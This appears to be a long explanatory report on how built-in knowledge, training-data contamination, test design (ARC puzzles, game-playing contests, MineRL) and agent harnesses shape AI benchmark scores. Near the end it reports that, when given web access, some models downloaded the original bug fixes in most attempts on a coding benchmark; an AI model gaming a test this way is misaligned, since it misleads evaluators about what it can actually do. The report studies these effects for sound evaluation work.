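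Sometimes the laboratory doesn't need experts. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a cheaper method. Developers ask a model to invent and solve tasks like those in a test, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the successful ones and repeat. After millions of tasks, the private test questions lie close to something in the training data, just as every input lies close to an entry in the table. The foundation believes this happened, by accident or on purpose, to its own earlier tests.

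How much practice helps depends on how different the new questions are from the old ones. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American mathematics contests for school students, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. On the AIME, many models scored 10 to 20% higher on the 2024 problems than expected from the human results, and one scored about 40% higher. The gap was much smaller on the less prominent HMMT, probably because fewer of its problems had got into training data.

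Strong models still did well on the new problems. The best, GPT-5, scored 95.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human contestants. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its developers could have trained it on these problems, but Balunovic and colleagues had already found in February 2025 that reasoning models' results on old contests carried over well to new ones. However, they also found that 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, mostly the easier ones, were similar to problems already online.

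Programming scores drop further. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), a system that solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified solved less than half that share of newly collected problems. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of familiarity, because experts had removed unclear problems from the older set. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* makes a more controlled comparison by repeating a test by Lo and Lo, who changed the requirements or starting code of 89 existing tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both kept about four fifths of their scores, so most of what they had learned carried over to slightly changed tasks.

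*ARC-AGI-3* concludes more generally that today's models can automate work in a domain if their training covers the domain's knowledge well enough and there is an exact way to check answers. It takes this as strong evidence that a model's ability to reason is tied to its knowledge, whereas human reasoning, it says, is not bound by domain knowledge.

The foundation draws the contrast too sharply. People reason badly about subjects they have not studied. In the MYCIN study, the medical student prescribed far worse than the specialists, despite having reference books and unlimited time. The foundation's point is stronger as a claim about learning. A student can become a specialist after a few years and some hundreds of patients, while developers need vast amounts of data to make a model equally good.

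### The Jacobian counterexample

Open problems in mathematics are the best place to test whether a model can do more than recall stored answers. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's language model Claude Fable 5 had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous old problem in algebra.

The conjecture concerns maps that take a point to another point using only polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of a map is a number, computed at each point, that measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space there. If it is never zero, the map is reversible close to every point, meaning that two nearby points never land in the same place. According to the conjecture, such a polynomial map must be reversible everywhere. The counterexample is a map in three dimensions:

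$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different points land in the same place:

$$F(0,0,-\tfrac14) = F(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}) = F(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}) = (-\tfrac14,0,0)$$

Anyone can check this by hand. For the point $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, the product $xy$ is $-\tfrac32$, so the first line gives $-\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14$. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked the map with proof software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

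In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explained why trial and error would be very unlikely to find the counterexample. For polynomials of this size, the determinant would normally have about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to cancel. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

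The answer was evidently not in the training text. A couple of days after the discovery, Cook (2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*) asked Claude what mathematicians had believed about the conjecture beforehand. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and the problem was still open.

Tao's explanation of why the map works uses familiar ingredients. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. These pairs give the three points. The difficult part is to reduce this multiplication to three dimensions without losing the property. Mathematicians worked out the explanation afterwards, so it does not show how Fable arrived at the map, but it suggests that textbooks already contained much of the necessary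 knowledge, though not this combination of it.

This is strong evidence against the view that language models only retrieve and blend what people have written. It also weakens Sutton's claim in the interview that they are "about mimicking people", though he set mathematics apart as closer to computation than to learning about the world.

The discovery is weaker evidence against the ARC Prize Foundation's position. Mathematics meets both of the foundation's conditions, since its literature is enormous and a proposed counterexample is easy to check. The discovery shows that a model can go beyond human knowledge in a domain that its training covers well, but it doesn't show how the same model would do in a domain with few texts and no quick way to check answers.

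### A schooled person

Mathematicians also learn from other people's work, and nobody credits their theorems to their teachers. Patel made this point when he asked Sutton whether school isn't training data. Sutton called schooling an exception and said that children, like squirrels, learn mainly by trying things. Patel answered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps that nobody could reason them all out, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton accepted this but considered such copying a small addition to learning by trial and error.

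Patel's comparison shows that knowledge does not count as built in merely because people wrote it down. If it did, no educated person's exam results would be evidence of ability. Knowledge from training does work like built-in knowledge when the developers chose the training data to match the test, or when that data included the test's questions.

Models still learn from far more data than people do. Brooks complained in 2019 that training sets ran to billions of examples where a person might need a handful, and a language model now trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If a mathematician had found the counterexample alone after an ordinary education, the mathematics would be just as good, but the result would be much stronger evidence of an ability to learn from little data.

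## Can a test be designed so that built-in knowledge does not help?

Developers can supply answers, methods or practice only for a task they anticipate. Some test designers have therefore kept the task secret until the test begins, or disguised it, so that the score reflects what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization. Their tests have prevented several kinds of preparation, but never all.

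### Rules that arrive when the game starts

In 1992 Barney Pell, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, proposed a contest called METAGAME. A computer would generate new games from a broad class that includes chess and checkers, and the competing programs would receive the rules only just before play began, so their programmers could not compile opening books in advance. Thielscher's *New Trends in General Game Playing* begins its history of the field with Pell's 1993 thesis.

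The main contest in general game playing began in 2005 at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The organisers complained that the programmers of a specialised player do most of the interesting analysis in advance, so the program might as well run by remote control. Deep Blue, for example, could not play checkers. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes the goal as programs that learn to play a wide variety of games from only a description of the rules.

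At the start of a match, a program called the game manager sends each player its role and the rules, written in a logical language. The rules of noughts and crosses take fewer than 50 lines, and those of chess take several hundred. Separate clocks limit the time for preparation and for each move. The organisers choose the games, which are often odd versions of familiar ones, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or noughts and crosses on nine boards at once.

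Entrants could not build in knowledge of the particular game, so they built in rules of thumb that suit many board games. Genesereth and Björnsson's examples include keeping plenty of legal moves available, leaving the opponent few, and preferring positions that resemble a winning one. Cluneplayer, the 2005 winner, used its preparation time to play practice games and decide how much weight to give each rule. In the 2006 final it gave a lot of weight to limiting its opponent's moves. The game was a kind of checkers with forced moves, and the best way Cluneplayer could find to limit the opponent was to sacrifice its own pieces, so it lost. The contest worked as intended here, since general knowledge that didn't fit the game was no help.

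Later winners relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo also used. CadiaPlayer, by Yngvi Björnsson and Hilmar Finnsson, played many partly random games from a position to the end and averaged the results. It won the contest in 2007, 2008 and 2012, and in 2012 it also beat a human in a demonstration match.

The programs were still weak at the analysis that programmers used to do for them. Suppose a game consists of two unrelated games played side by side, with 10 possible moves in each. A program that detects this can search each game separately, considering 10 moves at each step instead of 100 combinations. Researchers had published ways to find such structure by 2013, but no entrant had used them effectively in competition.

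The contest also helps the programs by giving them the exact rules, so they can simulate any line of play, and by using only finite games with no hidden information. Genesereth and Björnsson discuss harder versions. In one, programs would see only examples of play and have to infer the rules. In another, a program would get only sensors, controls and a meter showing how well it is doing. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's 2026 test, comes close to the second version because it provides no rules or stated goal.

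### Atari and Minecraft

In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets programs play old Atari video games. They proposed that researchers use five games to develop a method and choose its settings, then report results on 50 others. DeepMind similarly chose its Atari system's settings on a handful of games and used them unchanged on 49.

The split stops researchers from choosing different settings for each game, but it doesn't limit practice. DeepMind trained a new network on every game it reported, for about 38 days of playing time each. The split also relies on researchers choosing not to tune their programs on the test games, which are as public as the development games. By the time MuZero set its record on 57 Atari games, researchers had been publishing results on most of them for years, and any developer could see which ideas had worked.

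The MineRL competition, held from 2019 to 2021, policed its entrants much more closely. Entrants had to train a program to obtain a diamond in *Minecraft*, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to dig stone, a stone one to dig iron and an iron one to dig diamonds, so anyone who knows the game could write these steps into a program.

The organisers restricted hand-coded knowledge of this kind. They gave entrants a large collection of recordings of human players and capped each program's own practice at 8 million steps. Finalists submitted their training code instead of a trained network, and the organisers reran the training so that nobody could enter a program that had practised for longer. From 2020 they also encoded the program's inventory and available actions as strings of numbers whose meaning entrants did not know, though the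 program still saw the screen image.

No program obtained a diamond in 2019. In 2021 the organisers added a track that permitted any method, partly because the restrictions discouraged newcomers. Entrants on that track obtained a diamond, while those on the restricted track reported progress toward one. The comparison is rough because different people entered the two tracks, but knowledge of *Minecraft* evidently helped a lot.

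### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to accompany his 2019 argument about skill and intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell has one of ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. The test-taker gets two attempts.

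ARC-AGI-1 limits the benefit of preparation in three ways. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so a stored method for one should not solve another. The puzzles that determine official scores are private. And the puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls Core Knowledge, such as notions of objects, simple geometry and counting, which children typically acquire before the age of four. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that a set of public training puzzles exposes test-takers to all the Core Knowledge they will need.

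ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but has harder rules, often with several steps. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on the older test. Between two and ten untrained members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it.

The private puzzles come in two sets. The fully private set is used to decide the annual contest, and only a few trusted people have access to it. The "semi-private" set is used to test commercial models, which means sending the puzzles to the companies' computers. ARC Prize requires these companies to agree not to keep the data, but concedes that some puzzles may leak over time.

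### How the defences wore down

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-made "primitives", which are small grid operations such as reflecting the grid or picking out the largest object. The program tries combinations until one produces the correct output for every example, then applies it to the new grid. With 100 primitives, there are about a million combinations of up to three steps, and a computer can check them all on grids this small.

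The rules allowed this. The test assumes Core Knowledge, and an operation that picks out objects is Core Knowledge written as code. But a person who could study hundreds of public puzzles chose the primitives, and the program could not solve any puzzle whose rule those primitives couldn't express.

Two more recent programs also solved some puzzles with the help of built-in assumptions. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts with random weights on every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on one graphics card. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2's. It had no other data, so its success must owe a great deal to the structure its designers gave the network, such as treating rotated or recoloured versions of a puzzle alike. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is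 Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network, guided by pattern-matchers for Core Knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

Neural networks became the leading approach in the 2024 contest, mostly through test-time training, in which a network already trained on many puzzles adjusts its weights to the examples in the puzzle it is solving. This method solved 53.5% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) gives the best 2024 score as 55.5%. By December, a combination of many low-compute contest entries could solve 81%.

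That month OpenAI announced a preview of its o3 model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles at about $26 per puzzle, and 87.5% at about $4,560 per puzzle. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had reached 5%. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training contributed.

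The public training puzzles exist for test-takers to learn from, so OpenAI broke no rule by training on them either. But comparing the results with people's is a problem, because people can do the puzzles without having practised on hundreds of others.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports results for the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which was not trained directly on the puzzles. It solved 41% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. The drop of more than 20 points from the earlier version can't be attributed to the lack of training alone, because the released version was a different model that used less computing and had been adapted for chat. It scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, so whatever o3 had learned about the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles helped little, even on a test with the same format and the same Core Knowledge.

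In 2025 the defences failed more visibly. Testers give a model each puzzle as rows of digits, and ARC Prize's instructions leave out the test's name and the colour each digit stands for. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which match the colours the test uses. ARC Prize (2025) took this as a strong sign that the model had trained on a good deal of ARC data. That seems right, but the colour codes also appear in public code and papers, so the remark does not show that Gemini had seen any private puzzle. ARC Prize said it did not know how much this kind of exposure was helping models.

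The 2025 contest winner, a team from the chip company NVIDIA called NVARC, deliberately trained its model on practice puzzles. The team solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 each. According to NVIDIA, it did all the complex reasoning before the contest. Large models broke puzzles down into concepts and generated varied new puzzles, and the team trained a small model on these. During the contest, the small model only had to recognise patterns and adapt them to each puzzle. The organisers of general game playing had complained about almost the same arrangement, but with programmers doing the advance analysis instead of other models.

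Private puzzles therefore protect against stored answers, but much less against practice on generated puzzles that resemble them. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that future private sets will have to differ in kind from any public examples, but then test-takers will learn less from the public examples about what to expect. ARC Prize also watches the gap between a model's scores on public and semi-private puzzles, because a shrinking gap may mean the semi-private ones have leaked.

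### The 2026 results

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, nearly four times the previous year's winning score. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* required the programs to run without internet access, so they could not look anything up or pass the puzzles to a more powerful commercial model. Prize-winners also had to publish their code.

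Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, gives a much fuller description of one high-scoring entry. It reached 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which used the semi-private puzzles, and it contained:

- an openly available language model with 176 billion weights, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder compressed to fit the contest's hardware;
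- several copies of the model that each wrote programs to solve a puzzle and tested them;
- a "refiner" that inspected the candidate solutions and revised them;
- in one submission, weights that had undergone further training by reinforcement learning.

Frieder credits the score to many choices working together and not to any one component.

This entry and the 2020 winner both search for a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In 2020 a person had to write the operations the search could use. The language model writes its own, using what it learned from an enormous amount of human code and text, which probably includes many ARC puzzles. Much of the knowledge that used to be in the hand-written operations is now in the model.

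A model can get a respectable score without general training. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million weights, tiny by current standards, that learned from scratch and reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

Nobody could have stored answers to puzzles that only a few trusted people had seen, so Chen's 91.25% is good evidence that the program solves new puzzles of this type. It is weaker evidence of the ability to handle types of task that nobody prepared for, which the test was meant to measure. By the end, this type of puzzle was seven years old and had a large public literature. Faisal counts 8,466 teams across the 2026 contests for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

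### The priors that remain

Even a perfectly kept secret would not produce a test on which prior knowledge doesn't matter, because no one could solve the puzzles without any. Take a puzzle with a single example. The first grid has three rows and three columns and is empty except for a blue cell in the top left corner. In the second grid, the blue cell is in the top right corner. The new grid has its blue cell in the bottom left. At least three rules fit:

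| Rule | Example: blue cell moves to | New grid: blue cell moves to |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the grid left to right | Top right | Bottom right |
| Turn the grid a quarter turn clockwise | Top right | Top left |
| Always put the blue cell in the top right | Top right | Top right |

More examples would eliminate some of the alternative rules, but never all of them. A grid of nine cells in ten colours can be filled in $10^9$ ways, and for each way there is a rule that fits every example and gives that grid as the answer to the new puzzle. Nearly all these rules are absurd, but the examples don't exclude them. A test-taker gets the puzzle right by preferring the rules that its author also finds natural, and that preference is a prior.

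In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much such priors help people. They built a simple video game with ladders, enemies and a goal, then made versions that worked the same way but hid familiar cues. In some versions, plain coloured blocks replaced the recognisable objects, so a player could not tell a ladder from an enemy by looking. In others, the objects blended into the background, or things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. People took about two minutes to finish the ordinary game and more than 20 with the cues removed.

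A reinforcement-learning program needed millions of actions to learn the ordinary game, while people needed a few thousand. Hiding most of the cues made little difference to the program, because it had started with no knowledge that ladders are for climbing. Much of the human lead in the ordinary game must therefore come from what people already knew about objects and ladders, rather than from faster learning.

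When a person and a machine take the same test, the difference in their scores reflects both how well each learns and how much useful knowledge each already had. A test cannot remove the effect of that prior knowledge, so the argument for matching priors is that the designer should choose a small set of them, state them, and make sure both sides have them. Chollet chose Core Knowledge because every human has it and engineers can try to give it to a machine. A test that relied on English proverbs would be easier for a language model than for most of the world's population, and one that relied on the feel of tools in the hand would be easier for people.

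Chollet accepts that a test built this way is centred on humans. People write the puzzles, so a machine with quite different assumptions could be an excellent learner and still do badly. This limitation is reasonable when comparing machines with people, but it makes a low score on ARC weaker evidence than a high human score.

A designer can give a machine the priors that people have, by supplying primitives, a suitable network or the public training puzzles. A harder problem is that nobody can remove what a language model knows beyond those priors. ARC Prize aims to run the same procedure for every test-taker, human or machine, so that nobody benefits from "additional information, context, strategy, or answers". It can enforce this during the test, but it has no control over the model's earlier training and cannot run that training again the way the MineRL organisers did.

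## How much of an AI agent's score comes from the software around the model?

People can also help a language model after its training, through the software that connects it to its work. A model by itself only turns text into text. To repair a program, it needs software that shows it the files, carries out its commands and sends back the results. Researchers call this software a harness or scaffold, and the model and harness together an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known harnesses for programming. Leaderboards often credit an agent's score to the model, although the harness may have contributed a lot.

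### What a harness does at each step

Wang, Zhao and Ding tested agents on medical tasks. In *MedicalHarness* (2026), they describe a harness as three procedures that run in a loop around the model. At each step,

$$c_t = C(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the work at step $t$, including the files, the history and the remaining budget. The procedure $C$ turns the state into the context $c_t$, the text that the model receives. The model $\pi$ responds with an action $a_t$, such as a command. $U$ carries out the action, collects the result $o_t$ and updates the state. The remaining procedure checks whether to stop, for example when the agent has finished or run out of time.

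Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The first context contains the bug report, some general instructions and a list of tools, such as ones for reading files and running commands. The model outputs a command to run the tests, and the harness runs them and adds the error messages to the history. After a hundred steps, the history may be too long for the model's context window, so the harness drops old messages or has the model summarise them. If the model outputs a badly formed command, the harness may return an error message, try again or end the run.

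These choices involve no knowledge of the task, but they can decide whether the agent completes it. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark and studied the logs. A harness called PI sets no time limit on commands, and 34 runs got stuck waiting for a command that never returned. Another, OpenHands, ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them the model Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design succeeded in two other harnesses.

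Other parts of a harness can hold a lot of knowledge about the task. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, describe several places to put it:

- instructions that state the facts, rules or steps of the job;
- tools that carry out a whole procedure with one command;
- a shortened list of tools, without those the job doesn't need;
- checks that block an action if it breaks a rule.

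One test job was to process a company's equipment requests and keep each department within its budget. In a generic harness, a large model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored 97.3% and a small one (Gemma 4) scored 75.0%. The small model then ran in a harness with a fixed plan for the job, fewer tools and a check that stopped it from sending the same message twice. It scored 98.3% at 8% of the large model's cost.

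An AI system had written this harness after studying failed runs, so no person had to work out the plan. But like MYCIN's rules, the plan gave the agent the method before it saw the case. Yang and colleagues tested this approach with three small models on each of seven business tasks. The adapted harness significantly improved 16 of the 21 combinations, and seven of them caught up with the large model. It helped most when every case of a task followed the same steps, which is also when the method is easiest to supply in advance.

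### Separating the model from the harness

To separate the two contributions, an evaluator can run every model in every harness. Suppose two models and two harnesses give these scores:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 | 52.5 |
| Average | 45 | 57.5 | 51.25 |

Model B leads model A by 10 points in harness 1, but model A leads by 5 in harness 2. If a leaderboard used only one harness, the choice of harness would determine which model ranked higher.

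The usual analysis writes each score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$$

The overall average $\mu$ is 51.25. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is the model's average minus the overall average, which is −1.25 for A and +1.25 for B. The harness effect $\beta_h$, calculated the same way, is −6.25 for harness 1 and +6.25 for harness 2. If scores were just the sum of the overall average and these two effects, model A would score 51.25 − 1.25 − 6.25 = 43.75 in harness 1. It actually scores 40, and the difference of −3.75 is the interaction $\gamma_{mh}$, which measures how well this model and harness suit each other. The interaction is either +3.75 or −3.75 in every cell.

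Squaring each effect and adding over the four cells gives the share of the variation that each one accounts for:

- model: $4 \times 1.25^2 = 6.25$, or about 3% of the total of 218.75;
- harness: $4 \times 6.25^2 = 156.25$, or 71%;
- interaction: $4 \times 3.75^2 = 56.25$, or 26%.

The model and the software share credit for the interaction between them. Rules such as Shapley values can divide that credit, but the division depends on the rule. Agents' scores also vary between identical runs, so evaluators need several runs of each combination of model and software to distinguish the interaction from chance.

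These percentages describe only the four cells, not the harnesses in general. Suppose we replace model B with a much weaker model C, which scores 10 and 20. Harness 2 still adds 20 points to model A's score, but the shares are now about 83% for the model, 15% for the harness and 2% for the interaction. An evaluator can therefore make the harness look important by comparing similar models, or unimportant by comparing very different ones.

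### Why the 2026 studies disagree

Several studies from 2026 measured the effects of both the model and the harness and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they compared different things. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found that the model mattered far more. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each. Every model ran in its maker's own harness and in Terminus-2, a harness that works with any model. After adjustment for each benchmark's difficulty, the model effects spanned 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, about five times the 0.087 spanned by the harness effects. But the models ranged from GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap one, to the strongest that three leading companies then offered, so the model effect was bound to be large, as it was with model C.

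*DeltaScience* (2026) found the opposite on 65 private science tasks, such as reconstructing the edge of the plasma in a fusion reactor, with five runs per task. The model HY4 scored 38.3 in a harness called DSH and 27.3 in one called CodeBuddy, a difference of 11.0 points. Replacing HY4 with another model changed the score by only 5.1 points in CodeBuddy and 6.0 in DSH. CodeBuddy ran out of time more often, but it still trailed by 8.6 points with those runs excluded.

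The harness difference looks real, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 15.4, but it comes from a single swap. The model swaps were small. In CodeBuddy, for example, the alternative to HY4 was its lighter version, HY4 Flash. The 11 agents in the study scored from 19.8 to 61.3, but the highest and lowest used different harnesses, so the effect of a bigger model swap is unknown.

The strongest claim for the harness comes from a position paper. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, and among models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. They collected cases in which the model stayed the same:

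- Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The gain of 9.5 points is about twice the gap between the best and worst of six leading models in the standard harness.
- Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in one harness and 72 to 75% in its maker's own.
- The software company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2, and the success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

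The Vercel case suggests that adding more to a harness can make an agent worse. Zhang and colleagues concede that such cases don't identify the cause, because different teams with different budgets built the harnesses. They ran their own experiment with three models, three harnesses and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while the best and worst models in the same harness differed by 2.5 to 5.0 points. The calculation above attributes about 3% of the variation in their nine average scores to the model, 88% to the harness and 9% to the interaction between them.

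Two of Zhang and colleagues' design choices make the harness's effect look larger relative to the model's. They chose models that were close together on a leaderboard, and their simplest harness had no retries, error recovery or way to shorten the history. The order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, but gaps of a few points on 100 tasks may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their ratio holds elsewhere, and they limit their argument to comparable models on long tasks.

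Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three ready-made harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They also reran some combinations unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks from pass to fail or the reverse. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%.

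On a larger set of 445 tasks, the results ruled out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve pairwise comparisons between harnesses. With one model, the harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, one trailed another by 3.4 points, a difference that was statistically significant on its own and would have looked like a harness effect without the first run.

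Liu and Han did find exceptions. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably because it does not let a model continue a response that has hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. For one model, the choice of harness also changed the cost by a factor of three to four. The most striking difference came from web access. In early runs that allowed it, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the original repair in 71% of their attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the web.

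A simple harness can score well. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and cannot shorten the history, yet its average score over four models was only 0.2 points from Claude Code's on the larger set. Zhang and colleagues found much bigger differences between harnesses on the same benchmark, probably in part because they designed their three harnesses to differ in error recovery, checking and handling of the history, while Liu and Han used existing harnesses unchanged. The two studies also used different models, and neither tested which of these differences matters most.

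Weaker models seem to depend more on the harness. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness was 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 5.0 to 9.5 points for the other nine models. Models with higher average scores generally varied less across harnesses. Wang and colleagues tested five openly available models in five harnesses on their medical tasks. The model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and reruns for 18%. On two of the four kinds of task, the harnesses differed mainly in how often the agent gave any answer.

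The harness can change strong models' scores too. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li and colleagues gave agents 63 hard command-line tasks with up to eight hours for each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in PI, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 31 and 38. Claude was 8 percentage points ahead in OpenHands and 30 behind in PI. The study scored only one run per task, but Claude's drop of 17 tasks is far larger than reruns usually produce. One plausible reason for the gap in PI is that GPT set its own time limits on most of its commands there, while PI sets none.

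Someone who will use the whole agent may not care how much of its score comes from the model and how much from the harness. Zhang and colleagues accept this but argue that a leaderboard that ranks models has to separate the model's contribution. They ask evaluators to publish harness details and to test at least two models in each of two harnesses. Liu and Han would also rerun an unchanged combination of model and harness, a step that adds little expense but that most comparisons omit.

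### Adding expert knowledge

Two harnesses differ in dozens of ways, so swapping them does not show how much human knowledge of the task contributes. A more direct test keeps the model, harness and task the same and adds only the knowledge. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with skill files, which are folders an agent can open while it works. They contain written instructions for a kind of job and sometimes scripts, templates and examples.

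The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to natural science. The files had to contain expertise for a class of problems, not the solution to a single problem. Automatic checks rejected files that included a task's expected outputs, special numbers or exact commands. The task instructions never specified which files to use. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with the files and three times without.

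The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Three of the models ran in two harnesses each, which allows a comparison between adding knowledge and swapping the harness:

| Model | Harness | Without skill files | With skill files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% |
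| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% |

For these agents, adding the files (a few pages of expert advice) to the same harness raised the score by 11 to 25 points, while swapping one general-purpose harness for another without the files changed it by 1 to 5. For Claude and Gemini, the choice of harness mattered more with the files. Claude's scores in its two harnesses were less than a point apart without the files and 8 points apart with them. For GPT-5.5, the gap shrank from about 5 points to less than 1 with the files.

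The average gain is probably too high for ordinary work, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference and gave each agent files that experts had chosen for that task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested 84 of the tasks under more realistic conditions, and the benefit fell substantially when agents had to decide which files to open or search for them in a collection of 34,000. The files can also make performance worse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that in an earlier version of SkillsBench, agents did worse with the files on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points. These were tasks that the model already did well and where the files gave conflicting guidance.

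The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues attribute this to training data, which includes much more material on programming than on, say, processing scientific signals. Written expertise therefore helps most in subjects that the training data covers least.

Three agents also wrote their own skill files before starting, and they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no files. Some never opened the files they had written, some of the files were confidently wrong, and writing them took effort away from the task. The improvement therefore depended on the experts' knowledge, which the agents could not replace by writing their own advice.

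### Pokémon with and without aids

The aids around a model can change a lot over time, as they have with the Pokémon video games. The player walks around a map, collects creatures, uses them in battles and solves puzzles. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it promoted Pokémon as a test of the model. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, Claude needed an on-screen overlay to make sense of the game's world.

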